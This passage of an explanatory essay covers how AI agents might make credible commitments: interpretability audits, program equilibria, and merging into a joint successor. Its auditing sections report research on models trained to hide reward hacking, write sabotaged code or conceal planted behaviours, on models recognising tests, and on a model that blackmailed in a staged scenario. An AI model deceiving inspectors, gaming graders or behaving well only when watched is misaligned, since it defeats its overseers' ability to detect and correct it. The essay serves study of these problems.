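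Commenters on the forum version of her text, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, were more hopeful. One thought it at least somewhat likely that an advanced AI could verify another's commitments by examining its network, because scrutinizing a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. Another suggested that two AIs could test each other without understanding each other's networks. They could exchange copies of their code, and each could run the other's copy through invented situations, such as an opportunity to betray its partner.

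### What researchers can read in a model

Researchers have begun to test the empirical part of this disagreement on models in which they have planted a goal or a bad habit. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction.

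Researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the developer's summary of the work, an AI auditor using the method's descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The improvement is large, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, and invented claims about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

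*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for finding internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word later. The researchers applied it to a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. They found patterns for "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's responses, even on ordinary requests where its output looked unremarkable. They found no such patterns in an unmodified model. A planted goal can therefore be detected while the model is not acting on it, which is what A would need. But the patterns this method can detect make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so finding no suspicious words doesn't rule out a bad goal.

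Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of tools in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered models' internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only models' outputs. One of these internal tools, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have.

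Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the investigator averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then been trained with penalties for confessing. An agent that wanted to deceive an inspector would presumably try to resemble the hardest group.

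If A had only the best of these tools and treated every miss as a pass, 42% of fakes would get through, nearly five times the 8.6% it could tolerate in the higher-stakes game. The comparison is rough. Every AuditBench model hides something, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often an inspector would wrongly accuse an honest agent. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But researchers implanted these behaviours by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than goals that develop in other ways.

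To measure how often a detector misses deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, where an AI tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting on reflex, without intending to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may just be playing a part. Telling these cases apart from strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and the evidence may not settle such claims for present models. Better tools alone would not solve this problem. Even if somebody built a test that only 8.6% of fakes could pass, nobody could yet show that it met that standard.

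Current research can therefore sometimes expose a bad goal or suggest where an inspector should look, but it cannot certify that a model has no such goal. A needs that certification because it is deciding whether to hand over its resources.

### Training records and behaviour

A record of how B was trained could make the inspector's job much easier. In the audit of the model with a hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some auditors only the early training data, which included invented documents about the grading flaws. These auditors often searched for the right term and found the documents almost immediately. Auditors with the complete data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. If B has rewritten its own goals, the record would also have to include the rewriting, and A would have to know that B had left nothing out.

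B could avoid some of this difficulty by sending a delegate. Leskelä mentions training an agent for one negotiation while the other side watches. The delegate's history would be short and open to inspection. But carrying out the agreement afterwards would probably require a more generally capable agent, which A would also have to check.

A can look for evidence of the change in B's behaviour. Miller and colleagues expect an AI's actions to reveal something about its goals even if it never shows its code. It could act against its own interests to mislead observers, but doing so would set back its goals. An AI spread across many light-years would reveal more, because it would struggle to coordinate the pretence. However, B may behave well only while it thinks A is testing it.

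Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that these signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more or less frequent as expected when the researchers altered the model's internal state, and tended to decrease when they made the tests more realistic. The model's true belief can't be observed, so the percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspected anything.

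Another experiment examined whether such suspicion affects conduct. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario that gave it a motive and an opportunity, but sometimes did when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with the situation being fake. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognizing the test. If A tests B with a fake chance to betray A, B's restraint is good evidence only if B could not tell that the chance was fake.

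### What an inspection could miss

Even a perfect reading of B's network would not be enough. Leskelä points out that B might have changed something in its environment before the inspection, and that finding out would take a lot of resources. B could have the goals A hoped for while something it had already set in motion worked against the agreement. A would have to examine B's past actions and surroundings as well as B itself.

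The parties may also differ in ability. Leskelä expects AIs with different histories and areas of work to have different blind spots, so B might hide its intentions from A even if A is just as capable overall. This limits the commenter's argument that reading a network is easier than hiding intentions in it. Even if the argument holds between equals, it could fail when the agent hiding its intentions is much more capable.

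A change that is real when A inspects it might also not last. Miller and colleagues consider the possibility that an agent sincerely adopts new goals after arranging for its old ones to return later. Like A, the changed agent would want to find any such arrangement, because the return of its old goals would be a disaster by its new ones. But the search uses up resources, and A's remaining doubt makes the change less valuable to B. Where the danger is serious, A would want to inspect B repeatedly.

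### An arbitrator

If A and B can't read each other, a far more capable system might be able to read them both. Leskelä proposes an arbitrator, a trusted system that checks whether commitments are sincere and reports the result but does not punish anyone. She thinks agents with unusual preferences would accept an arbitrator more readily than an agency with the power to punish, because they would only have to believe that they will benefit from being able to make voluntary commitments. The arbitrator's founders could also refuse to let anyone use it for extortion.

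She suggests three possible builders. People at AI companies or safety organizations might set one up in advance. AI systems might build one together early in their deployment, while watching each other's work. Or a single agent that others already found unusually credible might offer the service in return for resources or security. Building the system jointly would make it hard for any one builder to bias it in secret, though the parties would still have to verify it.

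It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers still can't explain most of what happens in the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. She expects an arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. A commenter questioned the worm example because researchers have a map of the connections between the worm's neurons but, as far as he knew, not the strengths of those connections. An arbitrator with a complete copy of an AI's network would have both the connections and their strengths, and could run the network.

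The arbitrator would also have to grow with the agents it examined to stay ahead of them. Another commenter asked whether building one amounted to creating a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Leskelä's arbitrator would probably have no goals beyond its task, but the parties would be relying heavily on it having no others.

Leskelä considers the running costs a major weakness. In the trust game, a deal that would not otherwise happen gives A and B a combined gain of 4. If an arbitrator cost 1,000 a year to run, it would have to enable more than 250 such deals a year to produce a net gain. Deals that the parties could have secured through reputation don't count. An arbitrator is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when many agents share it, or when a few deals are extremely valuable, such as an agreement that prevents a war.

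The gains might run out once the parties had made most of the valuable commitments. Leskelä argues that this need not matter, because an arbitrator would then have done its job. If bargaining still failed often, there would be large gains to pay for the arbitrator. Her argument is convincing for commitments that stay in place once verified. But if agents keep rewriting themselves, or might return to their old goals, the arbitrator would have to keep checking them, and the parties would have to keep paying even if they made no new deals.

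### Chains of trust

Relying on existing trust would take less effort. Suppose A and B cannot read each other, but both can trust a third agent, M. A and M share many modules, so they understand each other's workings, while B and M have a long history together. M can then vouch for each to the other. Leskelä suggests that larger networks could work the same way, with agents selling each other the checks they are best placed to make.

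M would need a reason to take part. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory that gives a larger share of the gains to those who connect others. If the deal between A and B is worth 4 and can't happen without M, the formula gives each of the three a third of it. But an agent that earns fees from successful deals has a motive to approve bad ones, unless it would lose future business by making a false report.

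A's confidence in B falls with each intermediary it relies on. Suppose each link in the chain is 95% reliable and A is safe only if every link holds. With one intermediary there are two links, so A can be about 90% sure of B. That is more than enough for the original trust game, but less than the 92% A needs when betrayal leaves it with −20. If each link is 97% reliable, A can meet that threshold with one intermediary but not with two. A could ask for a second report through a different chain, but this would help only if the two chains were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Agents built from the same modules may share blind spots even if they understand each other well.

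## How can each party's commitment depend on the other's?

In the trust game only B could cheat, so a verified commitment by B was enough. In many agreements, both sides can cheat. Two AI systems that promise each other not to build weapons, for example, might each do better by building them anyway. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They play once, so neither has a reputation to protect.

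| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Suppose A binds itself to cooperate, perhaps by changing its goals, and B verifies the change. B now gets 3 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so it defects. A gets 0, which is worse than if it had never made the commitment, so neither party wants to bind itself first. The proposed solution is a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if the other party is committed in a specified way.

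*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) illustrates this with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire one, they settle amicably. A flexible lawyer exploits even a spouse who resolves to cooperate but has no lawyer. As long as lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does.

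Conditions can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if A commits to doing whatever B does and B commits to doing the opposite of A, they cannot both keep their commitments. Kalai and colleagues propose that each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the action that results from it. A shop can promise to match the price printed in its rival's advertisement, because that price is fixed before either shop responds.

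### Programs that read each other's code

Software offers a direct way to make each party's commitment depend on the other's, because one program can read another's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a model that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, in which A and B each submit a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

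Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, each gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets at most 1 and can't get the 5 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. The same holds for B, so neither gains by switching.

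This program's weakness is that it defects against anything but an exact copy of itself. An extra space is enough to end cooperation, and so is a harmless comment, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two such programs written in different languages would always defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to judge each one beforehand.

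Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, described an early tournament in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he recalled it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz and colleagues study one they call FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements.

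When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem. This is hard to see because each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question got it wrong at first, himself included.

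The theorem applies to any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to show why this is surprising. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove that statement.

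For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each program would find it, conclude that the other cooperates, and cooperate. So if S has a proof, S is true.
3. That conditional follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

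Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

The outcome depends on what each program tries to prove. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate also works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so two of these programs, given enough room to search, will prove that they both defect, and do so. Because this program seems more generous than FairBot, a designer relying on intuition would probably make the mistake of choosing it.

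FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not always be wise, because the opponent's designer might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that punishes anyone who would exploit the first.

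### Agents with limited computation

Barasz and colleagues prove their results for idealized agents with no limit on the length of the proofs they can find. Critch showed that the argument still works when each program looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is very small, both FairBots fail to find a proof and defect. They cooperate when their limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ. To show this, Critch had to prove a new version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

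The theorem guarantees that a large enough limit exists, but the search may still be impractical. The simplest method checks every possible string of characters, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues expect real systems to search more cleverly.

A proof-length limit that is too low makes FairBot miss some good deals, but it can hurt the generous program much more. Suppose the generous program meets one that always defects. A billion characters would be plenty to write down a proof of what the opponent will do, but Critch and colleagues point out that ten are too few. With a limit of ten, the generous program cooperates and gets 0.

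More fundamentally, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent. Neither claims to know whether something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

### Simulation instead of proof

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action. But if both programs do this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on without end. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

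Suppose ε is 5% and both parties submit this program. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies it, and so on back to the first. If B instead submits a program that always defects, B gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. B does better by cooperating and getting 3. A loses little to such a defector, averaging 0.95 instead of 1.

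The method resembles tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the other player's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated. The program doesn't need to understand its opponent, so the method works even against an opaque neural network, provided that the program can run an exact copy of the network and the copy can't tell that it is in a simulation.

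Programs of this kind can also cooperate with programs that use proof. Oesterheld examined such pairings in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) and explained a simple case to Filan. Suppose A's program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too", and B's program uses simulation. This is easy to prove, because B's program either cooperates at once or does what A's program does. Both programs therefore cooperate, and their designers could get 3 each without ever having spoken to each other.

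With three or more parties, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates two others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues fix this by controlling the random numbers that each simulated program receives, so that every simulation is closer to stopping than the one that started it. If the programs also share a common source of random numbers, they can reach almost any outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can support, but without that source, simulation cannot support all of these outcomes.

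### Which agreements can hold

Kalai and colleagues prove that if the parties have every device they need, conditional commitments can support any outcome of a two-party game that meets two requirements. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the parties could produce them by some choice of actions or by a lottery over actions. Each party must also get at least as much as it could get if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. The proof uses the threat in Tennenholtz's program, where any party that submits a different device faces the worst punishment the other can inflict. Taking part is voluntary, since each party can still play the original game without a commitment.

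In a single encounter, conditional commitments can support the same range of outcomes that patient players can support by dealing with each other repeatedly.

Some agreements also need a lottery that both sides trust. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two parties who can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. They can't take turns, because they play only once. If they chose at random independently, they could each average at most 3.125. If they tossed a fair coin to decide who gives way, they could each average 5. Neither has to trust the other's coin. Each can secretly pick heads or tails, with one party winning if the picks match and the other if they differ. Neither can change the odds as long as the other picks at random.

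### Agreements between parties with secrets

So far both parties have known all the payoffs. Fearon thought that states also go to war because they hide or misrepresent private information, such as their military strength. Letting them reveal this information could solve the problem, but some facts are dangerous to reveal.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers to divide it but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The first country believes this weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country gains 2 from a sneak attack that hits the weak point and loses 3 from one that misses.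 At even odds it would lose 0.5 on average, so it will attack only if it learns the location. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive an offer meant for a weak one, and go to war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. The second country's device would reveal everything only if the first country's device committed it to a fair division and no sneak attack. If the first country submitted any other device, it would learn nothing and the second country would punish it. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party, given what it privately knows, at least what it could expect under punishment, including those that leave no possible gain unused.

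In earlier work by Françoise Forges, parties could make conditional commitments but could not prove what they knew. An agreement therefore had to give nobody a reason to lie. This ruled out many good agreements, because under them a weak country would claim to be strong. Conditional disclosure removes this restriction, but only because Di Giovanni and Clifton assume that whatever a party discloses is true. An inspector would still have to check that the second country had not borrowed the tanks it showed.

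### Trusting a successor

An agent that commits itself by rewriting its own program has a similar problem, because it needs to know that its successor, the rewritten program, will act well. Löb's theorem allows two FairBots to cooperate, but it makes this harder to know.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the difficulty, building on work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. It arises for a machine that may take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved an action safe. The machine now knows that a proof exists, but to act, it must also know that if such a proof exists, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can establish this only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It therefore has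 to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that the proof will pass.

The problem is harder when an agent builds a successor, because nobody can check proofs the successor hasn't yet produced. The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system, which it can show to be sound. But the successor would face the same choice, and the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* notes that each generation's proof system would be weaker than the last.

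Weaver shows that a machine may be unable to act even if it is allowed to treat "there is a proof that this is safe" as equivalent to "this is safe". It might prove that one or the other holds without proving either one, and so fail to act even though both would permit the action. His remedy adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. To avoid contradiction, the system omits the general rule that whatever is assertible is true, so the agent's designers would have to let the agent act on assertibility instead.

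Another option is to stop demanding proof. According to the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly overcame the obstacle by moving to agents that reason with probabilities. But these agents could no longer use the form of cooperation that depends on Löb's theorem, so the researchers had to look for a replacement. For most agreements, giving up proof seems reasonable. Even when betrayal left A with −20 in the trust game, A needed to be only 92% sure of B, and an agent could accept a similar standard for its own successor.

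*Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that cooperating with another agent and trusting a successor are essentially the same task, since both require confidence in an agent too complex to predict fully. Commenters point out one difference, which is that another agent can hand over fake source code, whereas an agent that writes its own successor knows which code it wrote.

### What the theorems take for granted

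All of these results assume that each party can read the program that the other will use. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can interpret. But no method can work out what every program will do, and the parties may not want others to read their programs. Oesterheld notes that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

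Each party's program must also control what that party does. If A can show B one program and run another, or override its program after B's program has read it, A can defect against a cooperator and get 5. Conditional commitments solve the problem of who goes first, but something must still bind each party to the program it submitted. A company that publishes the code of its AI system has not bound itself to that code if its staff can change it overnight.

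Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems show which agreements could be stable, not which one the parties will reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither party gains by being the only one to change. Another equilibrium is a pair of programs under which A always cooperates and B cooperates only 60% of the time, with each defecting if the other party submits anything else. A then averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8. A accepts this because it would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. B could cooperate as little as one time in three before A had nothing to lose by refusing. If each party submits the program that favours itself, the programs don't match and both parties get 1.

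## Could the parties merge or build a joint successor?

Conditional commitments leave A and B as separate agents, so something still has to hold each of them to the program it submitted. A merger, in which the agents come to pursue one compromise set of goals, would remove that difficulty. If a single new agent took over everything A and B owned, neither would have any resources left to break a promise with.

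The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when the people who act for it pursue their own ends. Dai thought AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI that wants only an agreed combination of what the first two want, since it would have no ends of its own to pursue at their expense. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

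Dai credits the method of construction to Tim Freeman. It has four steps:

1. A and B bargain until they agree on a design for the new AI, including its goals.
2. They build it together, somewhere both can watch the whole process.
3. They transfer their resources to it, preferably a little at a time.
4. The original A and B shut down.

An agent that cares only about its goals need not mind the last step, but one that valued its own survival would want something in return for giving it up. Instead of merging fully, A and B could, for instance, build an AI whose only task is to enforce their agreements.

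Agents that cannot merge could each replace their goals with the same combined utility function. Dai thought this would work as well as merging if a trusted third party helped verify and enforce the change. But the process might stop just before it produced a singleton, because once only two groups remained, no third party would be left.

### Watching the construction

In a merger, A and B have to verify the new AI only while they are building it. Dai thought this "much easier" than finding out what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show an inspector a program that it doesn't run, or tamper with the instrument that reads its memory. The new AI can't do either before it is switched on. A and B can choose its parts, watch the code being installed and keep watching until it starts.

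The parties also don't have to let each other inspect their minds. B doesn't need to know what A actually wants, because the successor will pursue whatever goals they wrote into it. If A misstated its goals, it may have won a better bargain, but the successor will pursue the wrong goals on A's behalf.

Dai named the technique "secure joint construction" in the discussion of *freaky fairness*, a LessWrong post about programs that know each other's source code. He pointed out that two AIs could also use it to prove their code to each other while staying separate, with each rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched. AIs that can merge could therefore make the conditional commitments that depend on readable code, and Dai thought that merging and conditional commitments could achieve the same set of agreements. A merged agent avoids having to coordinate two bodies, but parties that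 are light-years apart would struggle to build anything together.

How much easier the checking becomes depends on what the parties build. If they can write the successor's goals into its code in a readable form, they can learn most of what they need to know by watching it being built. If they train a neural network, they can make sure that nobody secretly adds training data, but they still have to find out what goals the network has learned. Current auditing tools often fail at this, even when the auditor has the training data.

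The tools used to build the successor can also introduce flaws. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the code that A and B have read. If A is much more capable than B, A could also propose a design with a flaw that only A can notice. B's best protection might be to insist on a design simple enough for B to understand, even if a more complicated one would perform better.

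### What can go wrong during the transfer

Suppose A and B each own 50 units of resources and have built a successor that gives equal weight to their goals. If A transfers its 50 units first, B does better by keeping its own, because it then has 50 units to itself and the benefit of half of A's, for a total of 75.

Dai's solution is to make the successor's goals depend on who has transferred. If only one party has transferred, the successor acts exactly as that party would have. It pursues the compromise only when both have transferred, so neither loses by going first.

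The post's author asked Dai for a model precise enough to turn into a short program. Dai replied with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which a trusted service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. A and B each send a program and can then transfer their resources to a machine, which makes their moves for them. Suppose both send the same program, which cooperates if everyone has transferred and otherwise defects. If A holds back or sends a different program, the machine acting for B defects, so A gains nothing by deviating, just as with Tennenholtz's program. The model assumes that the service builds what it is told to, which real parties would find the hardest part to arrange.

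The successor must also be able to tell whether a transfer is complete. If B hides 10 of its 50 units and the successor divides the remaining 90 equally, B ends up with 55 and A with 45. Factories and land are hard to hide, but a secret discovery or a spare copy of B isn't. A copy that survived the fourth step could wait for years and then try to take back what the original gave away.

If A and B each start with 50 units and take turns transferring 5 to the successor, neither is ever more than 5 ahead of the other. Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into small ones relies on the same idea. Cheating also becomes less attractive as the transfer proceeds. Once each party has handed over half its resources, the successor has 50 units and each original has 25, so an original that backed out would face an agent with twice its resources.

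Small steps help less against a fault in the successor itself. A successor with a mistaken goal might behave well while the originals could still resist it, and act on that goal only after the originals had shut down. The parties could keep backup copies of themselves in case this happened, but then each would have to trust the other not to activate its backup early.

### How to divide the gains

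The simplest compromise goal is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions:

U = *w*U_A + (1 − *w*)U_B

Here *w* is the weight on A's goals, a number between 0 and 1. It means little until the parties agree on a scale for their utilities. Doubling all of A's utilities doesn't change what A would do on its own, but it doubles A's influence on the successor.

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units. The winner would get the remaining 80, so each expects 40 from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 40 and less than 60 is better for both. Peace saves 20 units, but the example doesn't determine how to divide them. A can demand 60 because B would do no worse with 40 than by fighting. B can demand 60 for the same reason, and if both insist, they won't reach a deal.

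Choosing a weight isn't enough to guarantee a split that both parties would accept either. If both parties value every unit equally, a successor with *w* at exactly one half is indifferent between all possible splits. If *w* is even slightly higher, the successor gives all 100 units to A, and B would have done better to fight. No weight makes the successor prefer a 55–45 split, so A and B would have to write that split into their agreement separately.

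Weights work better when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets. An even chance of 80 units is then worth the same as a certain 20, so both would accept any split that gives each at least 20. A successor with *w* at one half divides the resources equally, and one with *w* at two thirds gives A 80 units. Both parties therefore gain from any weight between one third and two thirds. They have more room to agree, but they still have to bargain over which weight in that range to use.

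One common rule gives each party what it could get alone and splits the surplus equally. In the war example, each party gets 40 plus half of 20, or 50. But the parties could disagree about what each would get alone. *freaky fairness* describes a game in which that amount depends on whether a party chooses its move before or after its opponent. The rule favours one player by a tiny amount under the first definition and the other player under the second. Letting the players choose their moves at random makes the definitions agree, but in a real negotiation each side would still have reason to exaggerate how well it could do without a deal.

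The parties may also sincerely disagree about who would win the war. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from fighting. Together they expect 112, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both.

A merger does help to make a settlement last. Dai imagines a country that would have a 90% chance of conquering its neighbour in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it would go to war anyway, so the weaker country's overall chance of being conquered would rise from 90% to 99%. A joint successor could roll the die after taking control of both countries' resources, when the loser could no longer start a war.

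### When no weighted sum is acceptable

Dai soon found a problem with his own proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), he imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or taking half the universe each.

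Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merged AI would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and an 88% chance of reaching the staple target. If it weights the two targets equally, trying for paperclips is worth 0.45 to it and trying for staples is worth 0.44, so it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can predict this and refuses to merge.

A joint successor that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it always chooses the option with the highest average utility, would not toss a coin to decide which AI's goal to pursue. The toss would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 44%, and both might prefer that to a war. But the successor would value the toss at 0.445 and making paperclips for certain at 0.45, so it would make paperclips. To such an agent, a lottery is never worth more than its best possible result. The two AIs could adjust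 the weights on their goals until they were exactly tied, but even slight evidence about which goal was easier would break the tie.

Dai concluded that two agents that are rational by the usual standard may refuse to merge into a third agent that is rational by the same standard, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. They need a machine that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result, even when its combined utility function would favour switching.

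Different beliefs can cause the same problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which would otherwise be worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Separately, each would try its guess, because the expected 2.7 units exceed the 2 it would give up. An AI that merged them and averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying either, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this, so they stay separate.

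### When the parties hold different beliefs

A policy is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. He proves that, for its policy to be efficient, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. As it observes the world, it must also multiply the weight it gives each party's interests by the probability that party had given to those observations.

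Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event an 80% chance of happening while B gives it 20%. If the event occurs, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the event doesn't occur, they are 0.2 and 0.8. If A and B make the same forecasts about a second, independent event and both events occur, A's weight rises to 0.94.

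A party with better forecasts gets more of what it wants because, Critch explains, the arrangement works as a bet. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide a cake between them or give one of them all of it. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. Both prefer the bet, and Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out.

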